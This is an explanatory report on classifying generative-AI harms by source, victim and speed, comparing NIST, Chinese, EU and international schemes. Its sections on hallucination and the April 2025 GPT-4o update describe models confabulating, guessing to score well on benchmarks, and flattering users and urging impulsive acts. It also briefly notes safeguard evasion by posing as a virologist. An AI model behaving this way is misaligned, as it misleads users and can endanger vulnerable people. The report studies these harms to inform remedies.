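# Classifying the harms of generative AI: in the model or in its use, to whom, and how fast

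## The terms and the main classification schemes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code by imitating patterns in its training data. The harms attributed to it range from false medical answers and non-consensual sexual images to job losses and the electricity that data centres use. Classifying a harm means recording where it comes from, whom it affects and how quickly it arrives. This helps people choose a remedy. Retraining a model does little about a product that a company has offered to the wrong people, and neither retraining the model nor changing who is offered the product helps much when the harm comes from millions of people relying on the same tool.

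Government agencies and expert groups have published several classification schemes since 2023. Much of their content overlaps, but they sometimes use the same word for different things, so the terms need to be defined first.

### One model, two products

A model is a trained network before anyone builds a product on it. A language model, for example, predicts how a text will go on and can therefore answer whatever someone types. A system is a model together with the instructions, filters, memory, tools and interface around it. Two firms can build different systems from the same language model. One writes instructions that limit it to cooking, connects it to a database of dishes and adds a shopping list. The other instructs it to respond warmly, gives it a memory of earlier conversations and adds a filter for messages about suicide. An application is a system that a firm offers for people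 to use, such as the first firm's recipe app or the second firm's counselling chatbot. An application can have many use cases, each with a particular purpose, setting and set of users. The counselling chatbot, with the same code, has one use case when a school gives it to fourteen-year-olds in exam season and another when an adult talks to it on the train home.

The company that trained the model is its developer, and the firms that put the two products into use are deployers. *Framing Risk*, a chapter of the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that developers often don't know how others will use their systems, while deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer never considered. The framework defines an AI system broadly, as an engineered or machine-based system that generates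 outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives. Read generously, this definition covers the bare model as well as the finished app, which is a reason to keep the more specific terms.

Suppose the model sometimes states invented facts with confidence, which NIST calls confabulation and most people call hallucination. In the recipe app, it tells a cook that rice left out overnight is safe to reheat. In the counselling chatbot, it gives the number of a crisis line that doesn't exist. This tendency is a hazard, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. NIST treats risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. Suppose the bad advice about rice reaches one cook in a thousand and the false number reaches one distressed user in ten thousand. The chatbot could still carry the greater risk, because food poisoning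 usually passes in a day or two and a suicidal person who finds nobody on the line may die.

Harm is a setback to someone's health, rights, property, opportunities or environment, compared with a stated baseline. An incident is an event in which an AI system has led to harm. If the cook distrusts the answer and throws the rice away, the hazard remains but no incident has occurred. Some bodies define incidents differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a workshop with more than 400 participants, includes cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) An attack that the deployer stops before anyone is harmed would apparently be an incident under NIST's description but not under the narrower definition above, so incident totals from different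 bodies may not be comparable.

The baseline is what would have happened without the AI system. The app leaves a cook worse off if they would otherwise have read the correct advice on the packet, but not if they would have eaten the rice anyway. The comparison is harder to make for groups. If the counselling chatbot works well in English and badly in Welsh, Welsh speakers get less from it than English speakers but may still be better off than with no counsellor at all. In a note to its supplement on generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually known by its subtitle as the Generative AI Profile, NIST accepts that people will disagree about when a disparity amounts to a harm. In discussing biased behaviour, it highlights cases where someone ends up worse off than with no AI system. These cases are clear examples, but they exclude every disparity in which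 the worse-served group still gains something, and many complaints about bias concern such disparities. Two people who classify the Welsh case differently may simply have chosen different baselines.

### NIST's four dimensions and its harm categories

In the Profile, NIST describes generative AI risks along four dimensions. One is the stage of the lifecycle at which a risk arises: design, development, deployment, operation or decommissioning. For example, a risk arises at decommissioning if a user who has confided in the counselling chatbot for a year could be hurt when the company switches it off.

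Scope is the dimension closest to the question of whether a harm lies in the model or in its use. A risk may exist at the level of an individual model or system, an application or implementation (a specific use case), or the ecosystem, beyond any single system or organisation. NIST's examples of ecosystem risks include effects on labour markets and creative economies, and "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model for decisions such as hiring or lending and are therefore prone to fail together.

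NIST puts model and system on one level, which is too coarse for classifying harms. A flaw from training and a missing suicide filter would be classified together, although a deployer can add a filter and only the developer can retrain the model. Recording model and system separately takes little extra work.

The source of a risk may be the design, training or operation of the model, human behaviour, or the interaction between a person and a system. Human behaviour includes abuse and misuse, and also unsafe repurposing by people who mean no harm, such as a teenager who uses the recipe app as a diet coach. Time scale separates risks that materialise abruptly from those that do so over long periods. In NIST's example, a harmful deepfake (a fabricated image of a real person) can cause emotional harm that is immediate, prolonged or both. When disinformation erodes trust in public institutions,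 it does so slowly.

Classifying a harm on one dimension doesn't determine where it falls on the others. A fault in the model can cause harm in a second or over a decade, and misuse can happen in one app or across the whole internet.

Besides the dimensions, the Profile lists twelve risks, including confabulation, data privacy, environmental impacts and "Human-AI Configuration", which covers over-reliance on AI systems and emotional entanglement with them. In a footnote, NIST suggests that the twelve could be grouped into technical or model risks, misuse by humans, and ecosystem or societal risks, but notes that some risks cut across these groups. Data privacy, for example, appears in all three. Human-AI Configuration is placed under misuse, although a lonely person who grows attached to a counselling chatbot is not misusing it.

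NIST limited the list to risks for which there was empirical evidence in mid-2024, so a risk's absence from the twelve doesn't mean it is small. Some of the assessments are also out of date, including the one for biological attacks, although that category of risk still applies. NIST cited research in which language models gave minimal help with planning such an attack beyond what a search engine offers. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that several companies had released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

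None of the four dimensions records who is harmed, so a classifier has to use NIST's 2023 framework for that, which groups examples of harm under people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people covers damage to a person's civil liberties, rights or safety, discrimination against a group, and harm to society at large. Harm to an organisation covers disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem means harm to a large interdependent system, such as global finance, a supply chain or the natural environment. NIST adds that the people harmed are not always the users. The counselling chatbot, for instance, may store a lot of information about a user's sister who has never used the chatbot herself.

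NIST therefore uses "ecosystem" in two senses. In the 2023 framework it means something that can be harmed, and in the 2024 Profile it means a level at which risk arises. Risk can arise at one level and cause harm at another. If every lender in a city relies on the same model and it misjudges one applicant, the risk arose at the ecosystem level but the harm fell on one person. Conversely, a single badly built trading system could disrupt a whole market.

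### China's framework and the International AI Safety Report

The Chinese scheme, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, comes closest to a plain division into model, use and society. A national standards committee, TC260, and the country's computer emergency response centre released it on 15 September 2025. Both bodies work under China's internet regulator, but the framework is not binding (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into technical standards quickly.

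According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary by a European standards project in China, the 2024 version of the framework divided risks into inherent risks and application risks. Together these covered algorithmic flaws, data security, and the ethical or cognitive problems that arise from using AI. Version 2.0 adds derivative risks, which are the social and environmental effects of large-scale adoption. These include job replacement, pressure on energy and resources, amplified bias, and threats to education and innovation.

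The boundaries between these categories blur for open models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer describe the drafters' concern that a defect in such a model could spread as users adapt and deploy the model. The risk would be inherent in the original model but would also appear in hundreds of applications.

Unlike the four NIST dimensions and the international report's categories, Version 2.0 also grades risks, on five levels from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC, the grade is based on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of the application. Intelligence and scale give some indication of how much damage is possible, but they don't measure harm, since a modest chatbot with few users can still contribute to a death.

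In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many kinds of task. Malicious use covers criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions are unreliability and loss of control, and systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

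The distinction between malfunction and malicious use depends largely on what the user wanted. If the recipe app tells a careless cook to mix two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas, that is a malfunction. It is malicious use if someone who wants to hurt a neighbour gets the app to produce the same sentence, even though the model and the text are identical. The scheme works well for deciding whether to look for an attacker or a defect, but classifying a harm as a malfunction doesn't settle whether the developer or the deployer should fix it.

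The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 edition. Bengio and colleagues limit it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. By contrast, NIST in 2024 excluded speculative risks from future systems.

The table places six harms from the running example in the three schemes. The placements follow the published category descriptions, but none of the bodies has classified these exact cases.

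| Harm | NIST's suggested grouping, 2024 | China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | International report, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model invents a food-safety fact | Model | Inherent | Malfunction |
| Criminals use it to write phishing messages | Misuse | Application | Malicious use |
| A user becomes emotionally dependent on the chatbot | Misuse | Derivative | Systemic |
| Biased answers reinforce existing prejudice | Model | Derivative | Outside the scope |
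| Running the model strains the electricity supply | Ecosystem | Derivative | Outside the scope |
| Cookery writers and counsellors lose work | Not among the twelve risks, but an example of ecosystem scope | Derivative | Systemic |

The schemes classify the invented fact and the phishing in the same way, but they differ on emotional dependence and bias. A property of the model, the way a person uses it and the scale of adoption all contribute to these two harms, and each scheme has to classify them by only one of these factors.

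### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean broad effects on society, such as changes in employment, that result from the use of AI across an economy. These effects can occur even if no single model is especially dangerous.

EU law ties the term "systemic risk" to the model. Under the AI Act of 2024, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant effect on the European market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties. The EU's code of practice (2025) names four systemic risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical,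 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The international report also covers all four, but under malicious use or malfunctions.

A model that helps a novice make a pathogen poses a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act but a malicious-use risk in the international report. The report classes the gradual loss of counselling jobs as a systemic risk, but under the Act someone would have to tie that loss to the capabilities of particular powerful models. Classifications that use "systemic" should therefore specify whose definition they follow. "Ecosystem-level" is a less ambiguous term for the combined effects of many uses.

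### Whether NIST has revised its framework

As of early December 2026, NIST has not published a revised *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework's web page carries a notice that version 1.0 "is being revised", and the 2023 text is still available to download. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure, which would supplement the framework.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to revise its 2023 framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is unclear whether NIST will make similar changes to the 2024 Profile, which has entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. A classification that cites NIST should give the year of the document, since NIST could remove a category from a later version while the harm it describes continues.

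In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last modified at the end of September 2026, lists the old framework under the new heading. An "SI incident" in a recent NIST document may involve something as ordinary as a recipe app.

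### The order of the questions

No single scheme covers everything a classifier needs, but together they suggest five questions: where the risk lies, who is harmed, how fast, how badly, and who can act. The risk may lie in the model, in the system or use built on it, or in many uses taken together. This question comes first because its answer determines what evidence to look for. Testing the model alone can show that it tends to invent telephone numbers, but not who will dial them. The questions of who is harmed and how fast come before severity, because a small loss to each of a million people over ten years has to be measured differently from a death this afternoon. Who can act comes last. For the false crisis line, the developer could train the model to invent less and the deployer could supply a checked number, and the choice between them depends on the earlier answers.

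## Deciding whether a risk lies in the model or in its use

A classifier can find out where a risk lies by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the harm changes too. There are three tests, which work best in this order:

1. Keep the model and change the use.
2. Keep the use and change the model.
3. Ask whether a change to the model alone, or to the application alone, would remove the harm.

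The table gives invented figures for two language models, A and B, in a recipe app and in a chat service for people in crisis.

| Harmful answers per 10,000 (invented figures) | Recipe app | Crisis chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 2 | 40 |
| Model B | 1 | 10 |

### Working through the tests

When model A moves from the recipe app to the crisis chat, its harmful answers rise from 2 to 40 per 10,000. Model B's rise from 1 to 10. The use matters a lot for two reasons, though the table doesn't show how much each contributes. People in crisis type different things and so get different answers, and some answers that are harmless to a cook are dangerous to someone in crisis. For example, "Skip dinner if you aren't hungry" is reasonable advice for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

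If the crisis chat's operator replaces model A with model B and changes nothing else, harmful answers fall from 40 to 10, so the model matters too. In the recipe app, the same replacement lowers the rate from 2 to 1, which could easily be chance. A tester would need more than 200,000 answers from each model to detect that difference reliably, but only 10,000 from each for the crisis chat. Someone who tested only the recipe app would probably report that the two models were equally safe.

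Hardly any change brings the rate of harm to zero, so asking what would remove the harm requires a standard for how much is acceptable. Suppose the operator of the crisis chat will tolerate 5 harmful answers per 10,000. Replacing model A with model B leaves 10, which is too many. Suppose also that a filter passes risky conversations to a human counsellor and stops nine in ten harmful answers from either model. Model A with the filter gives 4, so changing the application alone is enough. If the operator tolerates only 2, neither change is enough by itself, but model B with the filter gives 1. Tightening the standard changes the answer from "the application" to "both", so anyone classifying a harm should state the standard they used.

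Sometimes the harm remains even after both the model and the software that uses it are changed. If hundreds of employers screen applicants with the same model and one of them replaces its model and its hiring software, nearly all the others will still reject an applicant whom the old model misjudged. This suggests the risk is at the ecosystem level.

### Why the answer is often "both"

The table also shows how much the model, the use and the combination contribute. Model B in the recipe app gives 1 harmful answer per 10,000. Switching to model A adds 1, and moving model B to the crisis chat adds 9. If these effects added up, model A in the crisis chat would give 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 harmful answers. It gives 40. The other 29 come from the combination, which statisticians call an interaction. Model A must have some tendency that does little damage in the recipe app and a lot in the crisis chat.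 For example, it might agree too readily with whatever a user types. Agreeing with a user who says their family would be better off without them could lead to that user's death, whereas agreeing with a cook who wants to double the salt would only spoil a meal.

Ratios give a similar result here. Model A doubles the rate in the recipe app, and the crisis chat multiplies model B's rate by ten, so the ratios predict a figure of 20 for model A in the crisis chat. The two methods can disagree, however. If the actual figure had been 20, the ratios would have shown no interaction, but subtraction would still have left 9 answers unexplained. Subtraction is usually more useful for classifying harm because it counts answers, and each harmful answer may reach a person.

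Of the 40 harmful answers, replacing model A with model B prevents 30, or 75%, and using model A for recipes instead of crisis chats prevents 38, or 95%. These percentages add up to 170 because most of the harmful answers occur only when model A is used for crisis chats, so either change prevents them. It therefore makes no sense to divide the harm into a share for the model and a share for the use that add up to 100%.

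### Is safety a property of the model?

People disagree about how much anyone can learn by examining a model apart from its use. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question about a model without specifying a context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment looks like any other office email. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the text has no access to either. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails, including marketing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think the best defences are email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote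 the message. By the tests above, this risk would also lie mainly in the use, since any competent model can write such an email and replacing one with another changes little.

They make a similar argument about disinformation. Even if a model refused every request for false information, someone could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

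An application can sometimes supply the missing context. According to *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), safety systems that consider context usually infer it from the request, so a user can get past them by pretending to be a virologist. The paper proposes checking the user instead, for instance by confirming a university affiliation or running identity checks like those banks use. This changes the application and leaves the model as it is, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where defences belong. It wouldn't stop someone running a downloaded open model at home.

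Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse, including misuse without malice, such as cheating on homework. They think it applies less strongly to bias, toxic language and accidents. They also accept that studying models makes sense when the worry is that people rely on wrong answers, and cite a test by the AI Democracy Projects (2024) in which most models often answered election questions incorrectly. They allow exceptions even within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse requests for them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception.

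Narayanan and Kapoor originally gave non-consensual intimate images of adults as an example too, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in the picture has consented. A developer can block these images only by blocking all intimate images. Many developers do so, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a worthwhile trade, unlike blocking all emails. The correction makes their position more consistent but weakens the slogan in their title. If it can be worth refusing requests without knowing the context, then a lack of context doesn't rule out a fix in the model. Whether to make the fix also depends on how much harm it prevents and how many innocent requests it blocks.

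Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it. O'Keefe thinks choosing well takes skill, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either option entirely. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say aligning models is useful. They mostly ask where someone can judge safety, while O'Keefe asks where to intervene. In the invented table, nobody could have predicted the 40 harmful answers from the recipe app alone, but replacing model A is still a good idea.

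Biological weapons are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. They wrote in 2024 that information about creating pathogens was easy to find online and that the difficult parts were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the agent. They argued that a developer would have to make a model refuse all bioengineering to be sure it couldn't help with those steps. But a developer can reduce a risk without being sure of eliminating it, and the extra safeguards that Bengio and colleagues reported are meant to reduce this one.

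### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long assessed aircraft, medical devices and other products in the setting where people will use them. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. They use "upstream safety" for work on the general capabilities of AI models, such as whether a model can escape human control or help someone make a bomb.

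Their example of why the setting matters is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to work close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its makers need to limit the force of its touch and take particular care that its control software is reliable. In the factory the people at risk are more likely to be maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

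Engineers sometimes assess a component separately from any particular product. ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, allows this and calls such a component a "safety element out of context". McDermid and colleagues say this is difficult in practice because the engineers have to consider every possible use. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. A carmaker could fit one at every wheel, one at each front wheel plus one on the rear axle, or motors for the rear wheels only. Analysing all these arrangements was more complicated than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor, so a developer has even less chance of covering them all.

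How much a test result matters also depends on how the model is used. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours. When McDermid and colleagues wrote, attempts to get around models' safeguards succeeded in tens of percent of cases in some evaluations. They say this seems very far from acceptable, but that what is acceptable depends on the context, which the developers' safety frameworks largely leave out.

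Upstream tests can still help downstream engineers decide what to check. If a developer finds that a model performs worse when conditions differ from those in its training data, the maker of a self-driving car trained on French roads can check whether German road signs have the same meanings and sizes as French ones, since a smaller sign is harder to detect from a distance.

Two of the engineers' methods are useful for classifying harms from generative AI. Fault tree analysis starts with a hazard and works down to its causes. For the crisis chat, an analyst could start with a suicidal user who reaches nobody and list the possible causes: the model invented the telephone number, the filter blocked the conversation, or the helpline was full. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with a component's fault and works up to its consequences. An analyst who knows that the model invents telephone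 numbers would look for every place where the application might display one. That search could find a false number for a hospital or the police, which the fault tree alone could miss, but on its own it could miss the overloaded helpline.

### When software changes what a model can do

The two columns in the invented table differ in more than their users, because the crisis chat also has its own instructions, memory and filters. To find out which of these matters, someone classifying the risk has to change each one separately. Software around a model can also give it abilities that it doesn't have alone. If one of those abilities is dangerous, it is hard to say whether it belongs to the model or to the use.

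*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains" and describes three main sources. Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model works on an answer. With one such technique, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate instructions, narrow extra training or software that makes several copies of a model work together. Asset gain comes from something the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data on software vulnerabilities.

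According to Goemans and colleagues, most systems that people build on frontier models don't meaningfully extend what AI can do. Ordinary tools and prompts are so common that they don't change how safe the underlying model is. But a minority of systems make a large difference. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by connecting a language model to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. In 2024, Big Sleep became the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. In late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to misuse the model.

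The tests still work in these cases if the classifier changes the software separately from the model. If a system can no longer find software flaws without its debugger, the debugger contributed to the ability. If the system also fails when a weaker model replaces the original, the model contributed too. Goemans and colleagues expect simple tools to add less as models improve, but think complex systems can gain more from a better model. This is the same kind of interaction as the extra 29 harmful answers in the crisis chat.

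A developer can't test a model with all the software that other people will build after its release. Goemans and colleagues say that developers are therefore increasingly asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do over a given period, instead of what the model can do in general. They accept that testing and controlling the model itself remains necessary. Anyone who classifies a model as unable to do something dangerous should therefore state which tools and how much computing power the testers used. The classification may need revising when someone releases better software, even if the model hasn't changed.

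### Risks in more than one category

A risk can belong to more than one category. NIST, for example, lists data privacy under model risks, misuse and ecosystem risks. Data privacy covers leaking, disclosing or using sensitive data without authorisation, and identifying people from anonymous data.

A privacy risk can lie in the model or in its use. If a model has memorised a woman's address from its training data, it could reveal the address in any application, and the developer can retrain it or remove the data. A stalker could also ask a model to work out where she lives from holiday photographs, even if it has memorised nothing about her. If thousands of applications store what people tell them about their friends, she may lose control of a lot of information about herself even though no single application holds much of it.

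A company that classifies data privacy only as a model risk might clean its training data and do nothing about the stalker. NIST warns that measures against model or system risks may differ from those against use-case or ecosystem risks. Classifying a specific harm, such as a chatbot revealing a memorised address, is safer than classifying a whole topic such as privacy. Even a specific harm may need more than one label, as in the crisis chat.

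### Testing something other than what people use

Testers can also misjudge whether a risk lies in the model or in its use by testing a different configuration from the one the public uses. This was the subject of a dispute about voting information before the November 2026 US midterm elections.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a test of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to run it. The researchers asked common questions exactly as worded in Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions,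 Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Gardner concludes that the choice of platform matters more than the choice of question. Each platform combines a model with its own search tool, data and notices, so the results are not a ranking of models and can't show which of these parts caused the errors.

According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which software companies use to build the model into their own products. Most voters use the Claude website or app. The nonprofit that ran the test replied that it got similar results on the web interface.

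There are good reasons to think the interface could matter. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) explains that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current facts about a race by searching the web. Anthropic says that Claude can find current information when web search is on, and the company used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to check whether such questions triggered a search. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also add voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. A tester who reaches the model through a developer interface may not get all of these additions.

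Someone could settle the dispute by putting the same questions to the same model on the same days through both interfaces. If the web version made far fewer errors, the additions would explain most of the difference, and the results from the developer interface would be weak evidence of what voters saw. If the error rates were similar, Anthropic's explanation would fail, and the cause would more likely be the model or a search tool common to both. The nonprofit's reply favours this second explanation, provided that its web test was a fair comparison. For harm to voters, the consumer version is what matters. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were specifically about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

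Products can also change during a test. In an update on 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that Democracy Works data on registration, deadlines and polling places was now available directly in ChatGPT in the United States. Tests of ChatGPT at the start and end of October could therefore give different results even if the model stayed the same.

States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested tools closer to those voters use. The researchers chose the free version of ChatGPT and the AI interface that accompanies Google Search because both are free and easy to access. According to CyberScoop, users in six swing states submitted nearly 1,000 responses over two rounds. For Google, the testers used both private browsing and accounts with a history of visiting election-sceptical websites. This design gives a better estimate of what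 voters see but makes it harder to tell whether an error came from the model, the search results or the user's history.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a 2024 election test as a good reason to study models. That test would now need a second part, because so much of the answer comes from search. Anyone who publishes such a test should record the model version, interface, account type, date, any added instructions and whether search was on, so that others can repeat the test with one thing changed.

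## Risks that follow a model into every application

If training leaves a model with a bad tendency, such as inventing telephone numbers, every product built on it starts out with that tendency, and each deployer has to deal with it separately.

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to give the kinds of answers people want. Confabulation starts in pretraining, and post-training has reduced but not eliminated it.

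### Why models invent facts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

They prove that pretraining leads to errors like this even when every sentence in the training data is true. A model gives every possible statement a probability, so someone can use it as a judge by accepting the statements above a cutoff and rejecting the rest. If the model is a poor judge of some kind of fact, it must also make mistakes when it writes about facts of that kind:

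error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − calibration gap

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. The misclassification rate is how often the judge is wrong when half the statements it is given are true and half are false ones chosen at random. The judge's cutoff is 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model writes statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in the body of text the training data came from.

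Suppose this text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. For the other 20 people, it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each person has 364 false birthdays, which makes 36,400 in all, so the cutoff is 1/36,400. The model gives each date for an unfamiliar person a probability of 1/36,500, just below the cutoff, so as a judge it rejects all of those dates, including the 20 correct ones. Those 20 are a fifth of the true statements, which are half the mixture, so the misclassification rate is 10%.

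Doubling this gives 20%. Dividing the 100 valid statements by the 36,400 false ones gives 0.3%. The calibration gap is zero, because the 80 familiar birthdays make up 80% of both the text and the model's output. Subtracting 0.3% from 20% shows that the model must be wrong at least 19.7% of the time. Its actual error rate is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because it occasionally guesses a date correctly.

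If the model instead answers "I don't know" about the 20 unfamiliar people, it makes no errors, and the bound still holds because the calibration gap grows to 20%. The judge now accepts all of the model's output but only 80% of the training text. Pretraining discourages such a gap because it rewards the model for matching that text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that confabulation is inevitable only for models that have had no further training. Anyone could build a system that never confabulates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it say "I don't know" to everything else.

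Their paper also estimates that, for facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning relies on an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 20% of the birds someone sees in a wood belong to species they have seen only once, there is about a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species they have not seen before.

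The exact version of this bound subtracts terms that shrink as the training data grow. With a 20% share and a well-calibrated model, it guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% for a million training examples and about 19% for a billion.

The bound fits some kinds of fact better than others. Training data mention most national capitals many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But models often invent books and articles, even though real ones tend to appear in several places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks simply store titles less reliably than databases do.

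### Why grading rewards guesses

Post-training can teach a model to admit that it doesn't know something, but most tests give no credit for doing so. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave none. On a test of 100 such questions, a model with a 30% chance of being right on each scores about 30 if it always guesses and zero if it always abstains. Developers use these scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the one that guesses.

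If each wrong answer lost one point, the same guesser would score 30 − 70 = −40 and would do better to abstain. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. With a one-point penalty, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. Web search reduces confabulation, but the usual scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

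In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models from late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. They also tried a simple precaution in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The percentages in the table are calculated from their published scores and could be off by a point because of rounding.

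| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with self-check | Wrong with self-check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on accuracy. If each wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, Claude leads slightly, 7 points to 5. Ranking the models by how often they confabulate therefore gives a different order from ranking them by accuracy.

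The self-check also shows that a deployer can reduce a risk that comes from the model. It cut Gemini's wrong answers by about two thirds without retraining. But it takes three calls to the model instead of one and loses some right answers, and every deployer would have to add it.

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, got 57% of questions right on a different knowledge test and had a "hallucination rate" of 86%, according to the website Live in the Future. Because the two figures add up to more than 100%, the 86% evidently refers to the 43% of questions that the model didn't get right. That would mean it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking what each is a percentage of. None of these rates measures harm, which depends on whether an invented fact ends up in a pub quiz, a court filing or a patient's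 notes.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. "Sycophancy" is the usual name for this tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty.

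The cause was in post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

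A small change in how reward signals are weighted during training can be enough to make a model flatter its users. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give them 4 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If it counts for 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4, and training pushes the model towards flattery in every conversation.

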